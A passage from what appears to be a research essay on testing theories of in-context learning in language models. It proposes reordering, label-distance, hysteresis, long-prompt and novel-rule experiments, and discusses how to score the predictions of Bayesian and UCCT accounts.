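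A reordering test needs one task in which order should matter and one in which it shouldn't. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) includes both, with 50 random orders for each prompt. Fine-tuned models' predictions hardly varied with order when the earlier trials were independent judgements about which of three objects was the odd one out. They varied more, as they should, when each trial was a financial offer that depended on the previous answer. Random orders can miss a preference for recent examples because they mix early and late positions. The two extreme orders in the table above are more sensitive to this preference.

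Experiments also have to measure consistency across orders separately from accuracy. In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026), reordering the earlier datasets in a prompt changed a specially trained network's predictions by an average divergence of 0.0002. The predictions diverged from the exact Bayesian answer by 0.005, which is also small but 25 times as large.

### Equal priors at different distances

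Chang proposes keeping a rule fixed while varying how familiar its representation is to the model. UCCT predicts that more familiar versions will need fewer examples. A Bayesian would expect the same, because familiar versions usually have higher priors. The test can therefore separate the accounts only if the prior odds are equal across versions.

A researcher could use replacement labels to vary log-odds and distance separately. The experiment would need a set of film reviews and a few hundred words that might replace the label "positive". For each word, the researcher would measure its log-odds against "positive" without examples, and its distance from "positive" at a layer chosen beforehand. Some words will have the same log-odds but different distances, and others the same distance but different log-odds. Using the same reviews throughout would keep the density of the examples nearly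 constant, and the words should also be similar in length and frequency.

In the version of UCCT with + log k, increasing the distance by 0.5 multiplies the number of examples needed by e^0.5, or about 1.65. The maximum distance is 2, so one label can need at most about 7.4 times as many examples as another. If more distant labels needed no more examples than closer ones, the distance term would be wrong. If labels at the same distance needed different numbers of examples because their priors differed, distance alone would not be enough to predict the number needed.

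If more distant words did need more examples, the Bayesian account could still be correct. Once the starting log-odds are equal, distance can delay the switch only by making the log-odds rise more slowly. In the Bayesian account, the speed of the rise depends on the likelihood ratio, which researchers can estimate separately by stating each rule in words and recording the probability the model assigns to an example's label. If a label has a probability of 90% under the new rule and 1% under the old one, the example should add ln 90, or about 4.5, to the log-odds. The theory would need to include distance only if doing so improved on predictions made from these ratios.

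### There and back again

In 2025, Chang and colleagues predicted hysteresis, with a behaviour switching on and off at different thresholds. Chang's 2026 version has a single boundary, so it gives no reason to expect hysteresis.

To test for it, a researcher could give a model 20 examples of the new rule, then 20 of the old rule, then new-rule examples until the behaviour switches again. The figures below assume prior log-odds of −3 that don't fade. In the last row, the model switches to the new rule when that rule leads by eight examples and switches back when the lead falls to four.

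| | New-rule examples until the first switch | Old-rule examples until the switch back | New-rule examples until the second switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, 0.5 per example | 6 | 14 | 6 |
| Forgetting, factor of 0.9 | 9 | 2 | 15 |
| Belief dynamics, γ = 1 and α = 0.5 | 9 | 5 | 24 |
| Hysteresis | 8 | 16 | 8 |

The switch back can be slow without hysteresis. With equal weights it takes 14 examples instead of 6, because the first 20 examples have built up a lead. The sum of the first two columns is more informative, since it is 20 with equal weights, less with forgetting or belief dynamics, and more with hysteresis. The sum could also exceed 20 if early examples counted for more, which the reordering test would detect.

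Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Sticks*, ran the first half of this experiment on small transformers trained to predict linear and quadratic functions. Each prompt had up to 20 examples of one kind of function followed by up to 20 of the other. The error after the switch was larger when more examples came before it, and each further example of the second kind reduced the error by less than the one before. Transformers trained on linear functions first and quadratic ones afterwards adapted fastest when the prompt switched from linear to quadratic functions, but did much worse when it switched from quadratic to linear.

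These networks, like Feder and Urbanke's, had trained only on sequences that never changed, so this "stickiness" is not yet evidence of hysteresis or of a failure to follow Bayes' rule. Rød and colleagues never switched back to the first function, and they suggest comparing the networks with exact regression methods in later work.

A researcher could summarize the experiment by plotting the log-odds against the new rule's lead in examples and measuring the area between the outward and return curves. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) uses a similar measure for an agent's simulated mood. The area was zero for a control without memory and grew as the mood became slower to change. But a program outside the language model stored the mood, so the result is not evidence about in-context learning.

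### Very long prompts

Researchers could test for a late return to the prior by continuing to add new examples of the altered rule long after the model has adopted it. Simple Bayesian addition predicts that the log-odds of the altered rule will keep rising, and a version with forgetting predicts that they will level off. Only UCCT's over-baiting predicts that they will fall until the model returns to the old rule.

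Long prompts may simply cause more mistakes, and in a task with only two labels, every mistake looks like a return to the old rule. Arithmetic is a better task because most wrong answers fit neither rule. If over-baiting makes the share of answers that follow the new rule fall from 90% to 70%, most of the lost 20 points should go to answers that follow the old rule. If they go to assorted wrong answers instead, the longer prompt is probably just causing more mistakes.

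A second set of prompts should have only 16 examples, padded with irrelevant text to the length of the long prompts. If the old rule returns here too, the cause is length, not the number of examples. The prompts should also stay within the length the model was trained on. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), small transformers trained with more examples per prompt relied more on those examples for operations on bits and strings, but not for arithmetic modulo 10. A return to the prior might therefore appear in one model and not another because of how they were trained.

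### Rules that training didn't supply

A prompt made of invented words can still use a familiar rule. In one of Gao and Gao's prompts, groups of three nonsense words have the label "quil" if they end in "-om" and "zorp" if they end in "-ak". The model can't rely on the meaning of the words or the labels, but sorting words by their endings is a familiar task. A random table of answers would be new, but the model couldn't use some entries to infer the rest. The rule has to be regular enough for the model to infer but absent from the training text, which researchers can check only if they have access to that text.

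The strict Bayesian account, which assumes a fixed list of concepts, predicts that a model given examples of a rule outside that list will settle on the nearest familiar rule and improve no further. Chang likewise says that examples can't supply knowledge the model never acquired. If a model did learn a truly new rule from examples alone, that would count against both, but not against a Bayesian account with a broader prior, which could give the rule a small probability from the start.

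A model could also succeed by combining familiar skills. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) proves that a model can carry out a task with zero prior probability if someone breaks it into steps the model knows. Errors accumulate, so ten independent steps that each succeed 95% of the time will all succeed only about 60% of the time. Researchers should therefore test each step separately, then the whole rule with and without a list of the steps. If the model succeeds only with the list, it hasn't learned the rule from the examples.

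The instruction should stay the same throughout, because its wording can be unfamiliar too. Tong and colleagues cite "revert", which means "reply" in Indian English but usually "undo" in computer code. In their theory, one unfamiliar instruction shifts the odds by a fixed amount, which enough examples can outweigh. If every example comes with a different unfamiliar instruction, the odds can shift each time, so more examples might not help.

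### When the probabilities are hidden

Companies that sell access to closed models often hide token probabilities. Researchers can still estimate them by counting sampled replies, but this works poorly for strong priors. With m replies and a true probability p, the standard error of the estimated log-odds is about 1/√(m·p·(1 − p)). At a probability of 50%, 100 replies give a standard error of 0.2. At 1%, 100 replies include the rarer reply only once on average, and not at all 37% of the time. Measuring a prior of 1 in 10,000 with a standard error of 0.1 would take about a million replies. Locating a closed model's crossing point is therefore much easier than forecasting it from the prior.

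Researchers can still run reordering tests. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) compares how often 18 models changed their answers when the material in a prompt was reordered with how often they did so when the prompt was identical. The difference between the two rates is the effect of order. This comparison misses changes in probability that are too small to change an answer.

Researchers can also ask the model to state the probability of each rule. *From Prompts to Posteriors* checks whether the stated probabilities are consistent by treating them as prices for bets. If a model gives one rule a probability of 60% and the only alternative 50%, someone who buys a bet on each at those prices pays 1.10 for a guaranteed return of 1. But even consistent probabilities can differ from how often the model follows each rule.

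### Written reasoning before the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and by the end of it the answer may be nearly certain. Suppose that 70% of a model's lines of reasoning conclude that the new rule applies, and 30% that the old one does. The model then chooses the new rule's answer 70% of the time, but after any single line of reasoning the probability of that answer is close to 0 or 100%. To estimate that 70%, researchers have to sample many complete replies and average the results, even if they can see the token probabilities.

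Written reasoning can also change the result. Nguyen and colleagues gave six models lists of numbers and asked for the next number. Some prompts also stated a prior for the average, which in the strongest case was as informative as 36 of the numbers. They measured how many extra numbers a model would need to do equally well without the stated prior. The median for an ideal Bayesian was 34.6. Without written reasoning, none of the five models they could test reached a third of that. With written reasoning, four of the six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, had nearly the same error as the ideal Bayesian.

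In another test, the prompt warned that the stated prior had a 10% chance of being wrong, which lowered the prior's value to an ideal Bayesian to 5.0 numbers. GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 matched this value with reasoning but reached only about 1 without it. A predictor that never used the numbers to judge whether the stated prior was wrong would have scored 0.3. For some models, the runs with and without reasoning also differed in other ways, but Opus 4.6 showed the same gap when only the reasoning setting changed.

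*From Prompts to Posteriors* likewise reports that modern reasoning models could calculate some posteriors exactly. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed the same piece of evidence at different positions among neutral items. Qwen3 slightly overweighted early evidence, by 0.69 decibels, and written reasoning reduced this bias by 0.49 decibels. If the decibels refer to odds, as they usually do for evidence, the original bias changed the odds by about 17%.

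A model that writes out a Bayesian calculation may be using a formula it knows, in which case the calculation reveals little about how its network responds to examples. A prior stated in the prompt also differs from a habit learned in training, so these results don't show that reasoning helps a model set aside the usual meaning of a minus sign. Each of the six tests should therefore be run with and without reasoning, if the model supports both.

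### Scoring the predictions

A high correlation can hide large errors, so held-out log-likelihood is a better score. It is the sum of the log probabilities that a formula assigns to the model's answers, on data not used to fit the formula. Suppose the true probabilities at three prompt lengths are 20, 50 and 80%, and a formula predicts 35, 50 and 65%. The correlation is perfect, but over 1,000 answers divided equally among the three lengths, the formula would score about 36 units lower on average than the true probabilities, which corresponds to making the observed answers about e^36 times less probable.

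The held-out data should include the longest prompts and entire tasks. Each theory should also be compared with a rival model that has as many adjustable constants. Without steering, the belief dynamics model has three, so its rival could be an ordinary S-curve in the logarithm of N with an adjustable midpoint, slope and ceiling. For UCCT, the choice of layer and the definition of distance are adjustable too. If researchers try ten layers and report the best, they should allow a similar number of choices when fitting the rival model.

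Researchers should fit curves for single prompts as well as averages. To test whether a model's behavior switches suddenly on individual prompts, they would extend the same prompt one example at a time and use the early part of its curve to forecast the rest. They would need to repeat this with many sets of examples and many orderings of each set. *Order Matters* (2025) reports that reordering the same examples changed results about as much as choosing different ones, in open models with up to 27 billion parameters and in GPT-5-nano.

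Registering the predictions in advance would prevent researchers from adjusting a theory to fit the results. The record should include the prompts, the measure of distance, the forecast range for each crossing point and the result that would count as a failure. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* partly does this, because it fixed its orders before any model ran. For over-baiting, the record also needs a value for γ and a maximum prompt length.
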